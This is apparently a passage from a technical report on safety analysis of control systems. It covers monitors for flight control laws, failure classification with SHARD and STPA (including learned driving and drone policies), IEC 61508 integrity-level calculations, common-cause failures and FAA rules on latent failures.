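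Both accidents involved experimental rotorcraft at the limits of what anyone had flown, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in service. Chernetsov and Laabs note that the accident reports describe the effects of the errors but give almost no information about the errors themselves. They found no accident or incident in routine airline flights caused by a single requirement error in the control laws. However, they cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that nearly all serious accidents involving software can be traced to flawed requirements.

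EASA had also suggested the Falcon 7X incident of 2011 as a case to study. The stabiliser's runaway looked like an active failure, but Chernetsov and Laabs do not count it as a failure of the control laws, because it came from the soldering defect described in the last section. They look for the underlying mistake in the safety analysis. The original failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic review of how each part can fail and with what effects, had not clearly identified this failure or rated it as hazardous.

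The distinction affects what a monitor could have detected. A monitor that inspected only the output of the Falcon's control laws would have detected no fault, because the commands were correct while the stabiliser ran away. One that tracked the aircraft's motion could have detected the nose rising. In the two rotorcraft accidents, the control laws themselves issued the harmful commands, but each command followed from the inputs at that moment. To identify those commands as wrong, a monitor would have needed an independent estimate of how the aircraft should respond.

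### Testing 24 monitors

The Berlin researchers and the aircraft supplier Liebherr-Aerospace then designed and tested such monitors, as Ziehm (2024) summarizes in *Final Report on Project*. The 24 monitoring functions are much simpler than the control law, to reduce the chance that they contain errors of their own. Most of them only check whether the aircraft's behaviour, or the command to its control surfaces, is plausible, without computing a correct command.

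| Group | Number | An alarm follows when |
|---|---|---|
| Limit checks | 5 | the aircraft exceeds a fixed limit, for example on bank angle or speed |
| Hands-free checks | 5 | the aircraft moves too much without a matching pilot input |
| Sign checks | 3 | the aircraft moves against the pilot's input |
| Controllability checks | 2 | the aircraft hardly responds to a large pilot input |
| Protection checks | 4 | an active protection drives a control surface the wrong way |
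| Aileron sign and pitch trim checks | 2 | the aileron command contradicts the stick, or the trim adds to the load on the elevator |
| Comparators | 3 | the normal law's command differs too much from the direct law's |

The roll controllability check, for example, trips if the pilot pushes the stick more than halfway to one side and the aircraft then rolls at less than 3.4 degrees per second in the normal flight envelope. Like the failures it is meant to find, the check depends on its inputs, so it will never trip if the pilot doesn't push the stick that far.

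To test whether the monitors detected failures, the researchers ran 857 simulations that combined a starting condition, a manoeuvre such as a climb or a turn, and a failure. They kept only combinations in which the failure would be catastrophic, for instance because the aircraft banked beyond 90 degrees or could no longer bank by 45 degrees within 3.8 seconds. Hübener, Luckner and Weber, in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*, give the share of cases in which at least one of the 24 functions raised an alarm:

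| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| 16 runaways of various control surfaces | 97% to 100% each |
| Frozen command to the elevator | 92% |
| Frozen command to the ailerons | 80% |
| Reversed sign in the high-speed or angle-of-attack protection | 100% each |
| Excessive gain in roll | 100% |
| Excessive gain in pitch | 92% |
| Bank-angle protection switches on wrongly | 80% |
| Angle-of-attack protection switches on wrongly | 75% |
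| High-speed protection switches on wrongly | 67% |
| Pitch-attitude protection switches on wrongly | 38% |

The runaways were easy to detect, as one would expect of active failures. But the reactive class is a poor guide to how easily a failure can be detected. The monitors always detected the reversed signs and the excessive roll gain, which Chernetsov classes as reactive, because these errors drove the aircraft into an obviously abnormal state. They had more trouble with the frozen commands and the wrongly activated protections, both of which can leave the aircraft flying steadily while limiting the pilot's ability to manoeuvre it. EASA's *CS 25.671 General*, guidance on the control systems of large aeroplanes, lists a malfunctioning envelope protection among the causes of restricted control, in which a surface cannot reach its full deflection.

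The clearest example is the pitch-attitude protection, which multiplies the pilot's pitch input by zero when it switches on by mistake, so the stick no longer controls pitch. All the tests began in steady flight within the normal envelope, and the aircraft continued flying without exceeding any limit. The controllability check for the flight path was supposed to catch this failure, but it needed a nose-down input of more than half the stick's travel, and the simulated pilot never made one. Comparing elevator commands could have revealed the failure if the threshold had been lower, but this would also have caused more false alarms.

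Ziehm reports that the combined monitor effectively detected every failure except two, the wrong activation of the high-speed protection and of the pitch-attitude protection. He assumes that a real pilot who got no response would pull or push harder, which would trigger the check. This is plausible, but nobody in the project tested it with real pilots. Hübener and colleagues count only the pitch-attitude protection as an exception. The project treated a detection rate of 75% as acceptable, and the angle-of-attack protection was also just below that, at 74.5%.

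The researchers also checked whether the alarms came early enough to be useful. They considered an aircraft recoverable if the alarm came at least two seconds before the catastrophic condition, enough time for a pilot flying by hand to recognise the problem and react. Applying this requirement hardly changed the detection rates. However, the estimate is rough because the project did not simulate the switch to the backup law or the pilot's actions afterwards.

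### The price of false alarms

False alarms are a particular problem for a monitor of reactive failures, because a gust can also move an aircraft without or against the pilot's input. The researchers ran another 1,348 simulations covering normal and abrupt manoeuvres, turbulence and severe gusts. None of these runs contained a failure, so every alarm was false.

They allowed few false alarms because they assumed each one would switch the aircraft from the normal law to a simpler backup. The strict target was one false alarm in ten million flight hours, the rate at which they assumed aircraft lose the normal law today. For the feasibility study, they also accepted one in 100,000 hours, but said a real development project should aim for none.

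Hübener and colleagues applied these targets to a simulation by accounting for how often each condition occurs. They allowed no false alarms in normal operation, which happens on every flight. The most severe gust in the tests occurs about once in 70,000 flight hours, so even a monitor that tripped in 70% of such gusts would stay within the relaxed target. The worst monitors tripped in 22% of them, or about three false alarms per million flight hours. This rate meets the relaxed target but is roughly 30 times the strict one.

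Seven of the 24 functions gave no false alarms in any test, but three of those seven added little to failure detection. The researchers had added confirmation times to several checks so that a brief disturbance would not trigger them. But many failures then took the aircraft out of the normal envelope before the confirmation time ended, which switched the check off.

Ziehm reports that a reduced set of eleven functions was enough to detect the failures effectively, although his list contains only ten: limit checks on pitch and bank angle, hands-free checks on bank angle and sideslip, both controllability checks, the pitch-rate sign check, the angle-of-attack protection check, and comparisons of the elevator and aileron commands. Of all 24 functions, only the pitch-rate sign check and the angle-of-attack protection check gave false alarms in normal operation. The pitch-rate sign check gave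 false alarms in 15.5% of the normal-operation tests, but it was also the only function that ever detected the wrongly activated pitch-attitude protection.

Ziehm gives most weight to avoiding false alarms and includes neither of the two in the final list of recommended monitors. On the published results, the recommended monitors would therefore miss the pitch-attitude failure unless the pilot made large enough inputs. Hübener and colleagues suggest warning the pilot instead of switching control laws automatically, because a pilot knows whether the aircraft is in a gust or an abrupt manoeuvre. They see no alternative to automatic switching on an aircraft without a pilot.

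### Frozen commands and missing protections

The examples that Chernetsov and Laabs gave in May 2023 included no frozen commands. Chernetsov added them to the tests in November and classed them as active. This fits the wording of the definition, since a frozen command does not depend on any input, but the effect of the failure depends almost entirely on the inputs. If the elevator command freezes in steady flight, the aircraft stays in steady flight, so Chernetsov did not combine this failure with the hands-free manoeuvre, where it would have had no effect. The failure appears only when the pilot or a gust requires the elevator to move.

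"Input-independent" can describe either a failed controller's command or the difference between that command and the right one. In a runaway, both the wrong command and the difference arise without any particular input. A frozen command is also independent of the inputs, but its difference from the right command grows as the inputs change. This difference determines whether a test will reveal the failure. By that standard, a frozen command belongs with the weakened and reversed laws, which also match the healthy law when x is zero.

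Chernetsov also moved some failures from one class to the other. In May, a protection that switched on in normal flight counted as an active failure if it stayed on and a reactive one if it flickered. In the final list of tests, all wrongly activated protections are reactive. Every failure in that list that the researchers created by replacing the law's output with an artificial signal is active, and every failure that required a change to the law's code is reactive. The way they produced the failures may have influenced the labels, but the change also has a technical reason. A wrongly activated protection can push the nose down by itself and also stop the aircraft from responding to the stick, so one error can have an active and a reactive part.

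Neither version includes the failure of a protection to switch on, for the reason given in the last section. It would otherwise be a clear example of a reactive failure, because the output would be identical to a healthy law's until the aircraft came close to a limit. The limit checks might still raise an alarm once the aircraft had gone too far, but the alarm would switch control to the direct law, which may have no protections either.

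## Omission, commission, wrong value and wrong timing

Many safety analysts describe a failure by comparing a controller's output with the one it should have delivered. The output may be missing (omission), unwanted (commission), wrong in value or wrong in timing. An analyst can use these labels without knowing what went wrong inside the controller, which is convenient when the controller is a trained network. But the comparison only works if a correct output exists.

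In one example, a car with an automatic emergency brake is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. A neural network, trained on labelled camera images, detects obstacles and estimates their distances. A handwritten braking law commands a deceleration of 8 m/s² once the estimated distance falls to 30 m, and maintains it until the car stops. Stopping takes 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m, so the car halts 5 m short of the lorry. If the car instead brakes at b m/s² from s metres away and fails to stop in time, it hits the lorry at √(400 − 2bs) m/s.

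### Four viewpoints on a failure

The four viewpoints of Avižienis and colleagues also apply to the emergency brake. Under the first viewpoint, a request for 4 m/s² instead of 8 is a content failure, and a request that comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong time, is a timing failure. If both are wrong, the failure is either a halt, where the output stops or stays constant, or an erratic failure. The brake would fail erratically if the network's detections of the lorry flickered and the brakes pulsed at random. A halt is much the same as a passive failure. Erratic failures are active, and so are most content failures, although a request that is too weak is closer to a partial loss.

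Failures are also classified by detectability. When mud covers the camera, the failure is signalled if a dashboard light warns the driver, and unsignalled if the network reports a clear road and no light comes on. The warning mechanism can also fail, for example by turning on the light while the brake is working properly, which is a false alarm. Drivers might also call braking for a shadow a false alarm, but in this scheme it is a content failure of the brake itself.

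Consistency matters if the car's steering controller also uses the network's reports. If a message gets lost, the brake controller may receive "lorry ahead" while the steering controller still has "clear road". This is an inconsistent, or Byzantine, failure, and comparing the two copies would reveal it. If the network misses the lorry, both controllers receive the same wrong report, and the failure is consistent.

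The consequences of a failure range from minor to catastrophic. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic one is orders of magnitude larger. Braking for a shadow could be either, depending on whether a motorcycle is close behind.

### Guidewords

In a Hazard and Operability Study (HAZOP), a team of chemical engineers uses guidewords to search a plant's design for hazards. For example, they apply "more", "less" and "reverse" to the flow in a pipe and consider what would happen if it differed from the intended flow in each of these ways. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, adapted the method to computers and called it Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD). Analysts apply guidewords to each flow of information in a design, then look for causes, effects and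 existing protection.

Pumfrey took most of his guidewords from earlier research on computer failures. He added "commission" for cases in which a faulty system produces an output and a correctly working one would have produced none. Avižienis and colleagues use the same word more loosely, for any wrong action by a person. Pumfrey also divided wrong values into coarse ones, which the recipient can detect, and subtle ones, which it cannot. Applied to the emergency brake, the guidewords give these entries:

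| Guideword | Failure of the emergency brake | Result | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | the network misses the lorry and no request follows | hits the lorry at 20 m/s | passive |
| Commission | the network reports a shadow as an obstacle | brakes hard on a clear road | active |
| Early | the network halves all distances, so braking starts at 60 m | stops 35 m short | active |
| Late | the network doubles all distances, so braking starts at 15 m | hits the lorry at 12.6 m/s | passive until braking starts |
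| Coarse wrong value | the law requests 80 m/s², which no car can achieve | a range check can reject the request | active, or passive if the check blocks all braking |
| Subtle wrong value, too low | the law requests 4 m/s² | hits the lorry at 12.6 m/s | closer to passive |
| Subtle wrong value, too high | the law requests 10 m/s² | stops 10 m short, with less warning for traffic behind | active |

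The classes overlap. Braking at full strength from 15 m leads to the same impact speed as braking at half strength from 30 m, so an investigator who knows only that speed cannot tell whether the timing or the value was wrong. A braking request that comes 1.5 seconds late has the same effect as an omission, since the car has reached the lorry by then. Pumfrey describes an earlier scheme that treats every omission as an infinitely late output, or as an output with an empty value.

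Engineers ran into this overlap when they applied SHARD to a warship with two missile launchers, whose controllers exchanged messages to avoid firing at the same time. They debated whether a corrupted exchange was a timing failure or a series of omissions and commissions. Pumfrey preferred omissions and commissions because they can describe any corrupted sequence, which timing failures alone cannot always do. Described this way, the late braking in the table is an omission at 30 m followed by a commission at 15 m. This is a strange description, because a car 15 m from the lorry should be braking.

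The class also depends on which output the analyst examines. If a network doubles all distances, its output has the wrong value, and the braking law that uses this output then requests braking too late, which is a timing failure. SHARD analysts trace such failures backwards from the system's outputs towards its inputs.

Analysts can drop a deviation if they find no plausible cause for it. This is harder to justify for a trained network, because engineers can seldom show that the network will never produce a particular wrong output. Range checks also help less, since a network's distance estimate can be wrong and often still be a believable number.

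In one industrial trial, analysts applied SHARD to a partly finished design and found a problem that the project team had missed until it tested the equipment on a rig. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey warns that this one discovery distorts the comparison, and estimates that SHARD costs about as much as its alternatives.

### Unsafe control actions

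In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst case. They then draw a diagram of the controllers, commands and feedback, and examine each command in turn. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines an unsafe control action as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four kinds: the controller does not provide the command, provides it when it is unsafe, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it too long. The second kind includes commands of the wrong size or direction.

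For the emergency brake, suppose the hazards are too little distance to something ahead (H1), too little distance to traffic behind (H2), and leaving the lane (H3).

| Kind | Unsafe braking request | Hazard | Side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | no request while a lorry stands 25 m ahead | H1 | passive |
| Provided when unsafe | full braking on a clear road with a car close behind | H2 | active |
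| Provided, too little | 4 m/s² while a lorry stands 30 m ahead | H1 | closer to passive |
| Provided, too much | 10 m/s² with a car close behind | H2 | active |
| Provided, wrong direction | the left wheels brake harder than the right and the car swerves | H3 | active |
| Too early | braking starts at 60 m with a car close behind | H2 | active |
| Too late | braking starts at 15 m | H1 | passive until braking starts |
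| Out of order | the brakes go on before the engine power comes off | H1 | active |
| Stopped too soon | the network loses the lorry after one second and the request ends, with 14 m left and the car still doing 12 m/s | H1 | passive |
| Applied too long | the request continues after the lorry has driven off, and the car stands in a traffic lane | H2 | passive by definition, since the command has frozen, but it holds the car in danger |

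Leveson and Thomas want the context to describe the real situation, not the controller's estimate of it. An entry should therefore read "while a lorry stands 25 m ahead" rather than "when the network has missed the lorry", because the miss is a cause, and analysts look for causes in the next step. Most of the table would stay the same if a radar replaced the camera and network. The causes they list include a controller that receives correct feedback but misinterprets it, which fits a network that misses a lorry in a sharp image.

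STPA assumes the worst case, so a backup doesn't remove an entry from the table. If the emergency brake fails to stop the car, that failure stays in the table even though an alert driver might stop the car instead.

Some unsafe actions are hard to place in the four categories, which Leveson and Thomas call provably complete, because the boundaries depend on how engineers design the command. If the braking law sends a continuous request, losing track of the lorry after one second counts as "stopped too soon". If it sends separate start and stop commands, the same event is a stop command that comes too early. A learned policy may issue a new command twenty times a second, so the analyst has to decide which series of commands counts as one braking action.

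Analysts also disagree about how to classify wrong amounts. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which uses STPA for software with machine-learned parts, lists "incorrect" as a separate type, alongside absent and mistimed.

### Hazards without a wrong output

Suppose the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only 4 m/s². The network reports the lorry correctly, the braking law requests 8 m/s² at 30 m, and the car hits the lorry at 12.6 m/s. If the specification defines the correct output, no guideword applies to this request, because the brake did what its designers intended. An STPA analyst could still list it as braking that starts too late on a wet road.

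When a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in September 1993, its brakes and thrust reversers came on late because the software did not detect that it was on the ground. The software used two signs of ground contact, a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the water without spinning up. According to Thomas (2018), the wheel brakes took four seconds to come on and the thrust reversers took nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 m down a 2,800 m runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously injured. Thomas stresses that the software worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

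STPA and guideword analysis differ less in practice than in principle. Before applying guidewords, SHARD analysts check whether the intended operation is itself safe, and a team that thought of a wet runway and a crosswind could have found the problem at that stage. STPA analysts also have to think of contexts like the wet runway themselves, but STPA requires them to look for such contexts for every command. Analysts who apply guidewords to a specification they take as correct have no particular reason to return to it.

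A control action can also deviate without being hazardous. If the emergency brake acts 0.2 seconds late, the car stops 1 m short of the lorry instead of 5 m. Whether this deviation is hazardous depends on the distance the analysts required when they defined H1. STPA needs such limits as much as a specification does, but Leveson and Thomas leave several of theirs open. Their example of late braking on an aircraft gives the limit as "TBD seconds".

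Sometimes no output is safe. If a pedestrian steps out in front of the car while a lorry follows too closely, braking and not braking are both hazardous. STPA can list both, whereas an analyst using guidewords would first have to decide which is correct.

### Several acceptable outputs

Suppose engineers replace the braking law with a learned policy. A test driver starts braking 60 m from the lorry, at 4 m/s², and stops 10 m short of it. The policy waits until 30 m, brakes at 8 m/s² and stops 5 m short. At 45 m, the driver is braking and the policy is doing nothing. Compared with the driver's recording, the policy brakes too late and then too hard, but both stops are safe.

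If the policy can also steer, closeness to a recording may even favour the worse manoeuvre. Suppose a crate has fallen onto the road, and swerving 2 m to either side would clear it. The recorded driver swerves left. A policy that swerves right misses the crate but ends up 4 m from the recorded path, while a policy that drives straight on hits the crate but is 2 m from the recorded path. Training can produce the policy that drives straight on. If the recordings contain equal numbers of left and right swerves, and nothing in the images predicts which will occur, the path with the smallest squared error is the average of the two, which is straight ahead.

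It makes more sense to test whether the car can still avoid the hazard. With 8 m/s² of braking available, a car at speed v can stop if it is more than v²/16 metres from the obstacle, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. A policy that is not braking at 45 m has done nothing wrong yet, whatever the recording shows. If it is still not braking at 25 m and has no room to steer, that is an omission. This test requires knowing the available braking, but not a reference trajectory. On the wet road, the stopping distance increases to 50 m, so not braking at 45 m would already be a failure.

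Handwritten control laws raise the same problem in a milder form. Two well-designed autopilots can fly different paths to the same runway.

Analysts can also use guidewords when several outputs are acceptable, if they define the guidewords by conditions instead of a reference motion. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) does this for MammoBot, a two-armed research robot that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position during breast X-rays. An omission means the robot does not help when the situation requires it. A commission means it acts without a valid trigger, such as a user's command, and an early action may be one that begins before a task condition holds. Some of the limits come from the system requirements. The robot must respond to the radiographer in less than a second and hold the required posture to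 within 5 mm, and many different arm movements could satisfy both requirements.

Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for the interaction between people and the robot. They found that many hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and misread system states rather than failed components. They predicted these hazards from an early design and did not observe them with patients.

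### STPA on a learned drone policy

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy flies a small simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest and must stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles. On a conventional drone, analysts could examine navigation, stability control and obstacle avoidance as separate modules. The policy has no such modules, so *RL-STPA* divided the mission into phases and concentrated on the phase in which the drone must get round a tree.

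In the easiest test, with one tree and no wind, the drone reached the other side in all 20 flights but broke the 0.25 m limit on the way. The success rate alone does not show this. An analysis of the drone's components would probably have missed it too, because the laser scanner, satellite navigation and motors had no faults, but Senczyszyn and colleagues did not carry out a component-by-component analysis for comparison. With only 20 flights, the true crash rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, even though none of them crashed.

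Performance fell as the tests became harder. The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind. It was 95% in wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s.

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance that was too weak or, in the 9 m/s wind, sometimes too strong. They classify these failures as "stopped too soon, applied too long", although Leveson and Thomas would classify them as "provided when unsafe". The attribution is also uncertain, because Senczyszyn and colleagues inferred it from the drone's paths, and a drone can pass too close to a tree by turning either too weakly or too late. To tell which happened, the researchers would have needed a standard for when the turn should have begun.

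The hazard was easier to measure because measuring it did not require a correct path. Senczyszyn and colleagues scored the flights with a penalty that is zero at the separation limit and rises to 5 at contact.

They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 m/s. This is hard to reconcile with their results, since one flight in twenty failed at that wind speed and the drone flew too close to the tree even in still air. They planned further training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for future work.

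## Random or systematic, safe or dangerous, detected or undetected

A gas valve's failure to close is random if its spring has broken and systematic if a programmer reversed a condition in the code that closes it. The burner stays lit in both cases. Engineers can estimate how often such springs break and use that rate in calculations, but they have no comparable figure for the reversed condition.

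### Random and systematic failures

Random hardware failures come from physical processes such as fatigue, corrosion and overheating. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will break, but among many similar valves the share that breaks each year is fairly steady. Engineers express this share as a failure rate, λ. If λ is one per million hours, about nine of a company's 1,000 valves will fail each year.

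A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or training, and it recurs whenever the same circumstances arise. Replacing the valve's controller with a new copy fixes a burnt-out chip but not a reversed condition in the code, because the new copy contains the same code. Engineers have to find the mistake and correct it in every unit.

Some failures can be described as both random and systematic. The soldering defect behind the Falcon 7X runaway was a manufacturing flaw, but it may have occurred in that particular unit by chance. Engineers can include such defects in the failure rate if one joint in a million is bad, but the failure is systematic if the production line spoils the same joint in every unit.

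Systematic failures can also look random. The landing logic in the Warsaw accident would always respond the same way to the same wheel loads and wheel speeds. But crosswinds and wet runways occur irregularly, so an observer who recorded only the braking delays would see a fault that appeared random.

### Safe, dangerous, detected and undetected

IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, further classifies hardware failures in protective devices as safe or dangerous, and as detected or undetected. Suppose an industrial boiler has a cutoff, separate from its thermostat, that closes the gas valve when the water gets too hot. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the cutoff unable to do this, and otherwise safe. It is detected if an automatic self-test finds it, and otherwise undetected. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a book on the calculations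 for such devices, abbreviates the four combinations to SD, SU, DD and DU.

| | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | SD: a sensor wire breaks, and the cutoff shuts off the gas and reports the broken wire | SU: a worn relay shuts off the gas without any fault message |
| Dangerous | DD: the temperature reading freezes, and a comparison with a second sensor reveals it | DU: the valve sticks open, and nobody notices until it has to close |

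Unlike in the runaway examples, the safe failures here are active and the dangerous ones passive, because a boiler without gas simply cools down.

The word "safe" refers only to the protective function under analysis. If the emergency brake from the last section brakes for a shadow, it can still stop the car for a lorry, so the failure counts as safe even if another car runs into the back of the braking car. To count the failure as dangerous, analysts have to define a second safety function, such as not braking without cause.

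Two ratios summarize the classes. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected:

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

If the cutoff has five safe failures, four dangerous detected failures and one dangerous undetected failure per million hours, its diagnostic coverage is 80% and its safe failure fraction is 90%. Detected dangerous failures raise both percentages because operators can repair the cutoff or shut down the boiler.

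The safe failure fraction can be misleading. If a designer adds parts that triple the rate of needless gas shutoffs, which count as safe failures, the fraction rises to 95%, but the cutoff is no better at stopping an overheating boiler.

Diagnostic coverage depends on which faults a self-test can detect. A checksum over a neural network's stored parameters would detect that a memory fault had altered one of them, but not that the parameters were already unsuitable when training ended.

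### From a failure rate to an integrity level

Dangerous undetected failures matter most because they persist until somebody tests the cutoff. Suppose technicians test it every T hours and repair whatever they find. The probability that it has failed undetected t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λ_DU t), which is very close to λ_DU t as long as the result is small. This probability rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λ_DU T, so its average is half the final value:

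PFD_avg ≈ λ_DU T / 2

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the cutoff does not work when the boiler overheats. If the cutoff has one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), its average PFD is about 0.0044. If the boiler overheats once a year, the cutoff will fail to stop it about once every 230 years.

The 2024 presentation *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* gives a fuller formula that includes detected failures and repair time. If the boiler keeps running during repairs and each repair takes eight hours, the four detected failures per million hours add only 0.00003 to the average. Detected failures are four times as common as undetected ones, but they last hours instead of months.

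IEC 61508 uses ranges of these probabilities to define four safety integrity levels (SILs). The last column of the table shows how often technicians would have to test the example cutoff to reach each level's range.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in continuous use | Test interval for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | less than about 23 years |
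| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | less than about 2.3 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | less than about 12 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | less than about 8 days |

With yearly tests, the cutoff falls in the range for SIL 2. To qualify for that level, it must also meet requirements for redundancy and for the quality of the design process. A manufacturer therefore can't reach SIL 4 just by asking customers to test the cutoff every week.

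*Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* points out that the simple formula holds only for very small failure rates. The formula also assumes perfect tests and repairs. Suppose the yearly test misses a tenth of the undetected failures, perhaps because technicians check that the valve moves but not that it seals. Those failures accumulate for as long as the cutoff is in service. Over 20 years, the average probability of failure on demand is about 0.013, which is only in the SIL 1 range.

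According to Lundteigen and Rausand in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, the IEC formulas also assume exponentially distributed times to failure, so they treat an old valve as no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. That is roughly true in the middle of a part's life. The FAA likewise wants manufacturers to use failure rates from this period, after early defects have shown up and before parts wear out. Where ageing matters, manufacturers have to work out when to replace the part.

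A flight control law or a driving policy works continuously rather than on demand, so a dangerous failure can cause harm almost immediately. For such functions, engineers use the dangerous failures per hour in the third column of the table. Most learned controllers belong in this group.

### Failures that several channels share

Engineers could add a second cutoff with its own sensor and valve. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed t hours after a test is about (λ_DU t)². Its average over the year is λ_DU²T²/3, or 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for one cutoff.

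But two cutoffs made in the same factory, installed in the same hot room and maintained by the same technician may fail for the same reason. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* represents this with a fraction β, the share of failures that affect all channels at once. Redundancy does not protect against these failures, so they contribute βλ_DU T/2 regardless of the number of channels. The table compares four arrangements of the cutoff, ignoring detected failures and repair time, and uses a β of 10% only as an illustration.

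| Arrangement | The gas shuts off if | PFD without shared causes | PFD with β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | it works | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Two channels, both needed | both work | 0.0088 | 0.0088 |
| Two channels, either sufficient | at least one works | 0.000026 | 0.00046 |
| Three channels, two needed | at least two work | 0.000077 | 0.00050 |

The formula for two channels that must both work has no β, so its result is slightly pessimistic. In the last two rows, shared causes account for most of the risk when β is 10%. Adding more identical cutoffs would not help much, because the shared failures alone contribute 0.00044.

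A common-mode failure occurs when several channels fail in the same way. The FAA lists many possible causes, including a sensor that supplies several systems, loss of power or cooling, leaking fluids, a local fire, and mistakes in requirements, design or maintenance. Analysts separately examine equipment that sits close together, outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and mistakes that could affect several channels.

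The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A design mistake present in all three channels of a system could therefore make the system unacceptable under the fail-safe principle, regardless of how reliable each channel is.

Engineers therefore often give the channels different sensors and processors, and programs written by separate teams. In a boiler, one cutoff might use an electronic thermometer and the other a metal strip that bends as it heats and opens a contact. A software mistake or a power surge could disable the electronic cutoff and leave the metal strip working.

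Building channels differently does not help if the mistake is in a specification they share, as with the flight computers that Chernetsov and Laabs described. Two neural networks with different structures may also have the same blind spots if engineers trained them on the same recordings. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, requires a minimum amount of redundancy to compensate for design flaws that engineers have failed to remove. Redundancy can do this only if the channels do not share the flaw.

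### Severity classes and probability targets

For airliners, the allowed probability of a failure depends on how bad the consequences would be. The FAA has four classes of failure condition that affect safety, each with a target for the average probability per flight hour.

| Class | Typical consequences | Allowed probability per flight hour | FAA's term for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | around 10⁻³ or less | probable |
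| Major | much smaller safety margins, much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | around 10⁻⁵ or less | remote |
| Hazardous | a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | around 10⁻⁷ or less | extremely remote |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | around 10⁻⁹ or less | extremely improbable |

The target for minor conditions is only a reference value, and manufacturers do not have to calculate whether they meet it. For catastrophic conditions, the FAA accepts results up to about three times the target, because component failure rates are rarely known precisely.

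The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to rough estimates by the British aviation authority. For Concorde in the 1960s, the authority assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of such accidents to the aircraft's systems. This left an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures. The authority then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them.

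A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so nobody can confirm such a figure with test flights before certification. The FAA also doesn't accept a calculation as sufficient proof. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure condition can occur, a calculated result below 10⁻⁹ does not make the design acceptable.

### Latent failures

A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, like the dangerous undetected failures of the boiler cutoff. If one of the flight-control-law monitors described earlier stopped working without a warning, the aircraft would fly normally until the control law itself failed.

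The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024) tightened the requirements for such failures. According to the FAA, the earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an airliner on which a latent failure and one other failure could together cause a catastrophe. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures, those that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition, as far as is practical. Where elimination is not practical, they must minimize how long the failure can go unnoticed. Neither requirement applies if the system would still meet the targets for hazardous and catastrophic conditions with the latent failure present.

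Stricter conditions apply if two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden (latent) for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further protection is impractical and that, once any one latent failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe is remote, or around 10⁻⁵ per hour. The latent failures that could combine with any given active failure must also have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000.

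An example based on figures in the FAA's guidance shows the effect of the last condition. A backup fails silently four times per million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. By the end of that interval, the probability that it has failed is 0.004. If the main system fails once in ten million hours, the combined probability is 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which meets the target for a catastrophic condition. The design is still unacceptable because the backup's 0.004 exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking the backup every 250 hours would lower that probability to the limit.

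The FAA's figure is for the end of the interval, so it is twice the average that the IEC formula would give. The extra limit addresses a weakness of fleet averages, which can look acceptable while some aircraft fly for weeks one failure away from an accident.

The FAA first proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for all significant latent failures. The avionics manufacturer Garmin objected that the limit would apply no matter how many other failures had to coincide. The FAA then moved the general limit into its guidance, as one possible way to comply, and kept it in the rule for catastrophes that can result from just two failures.

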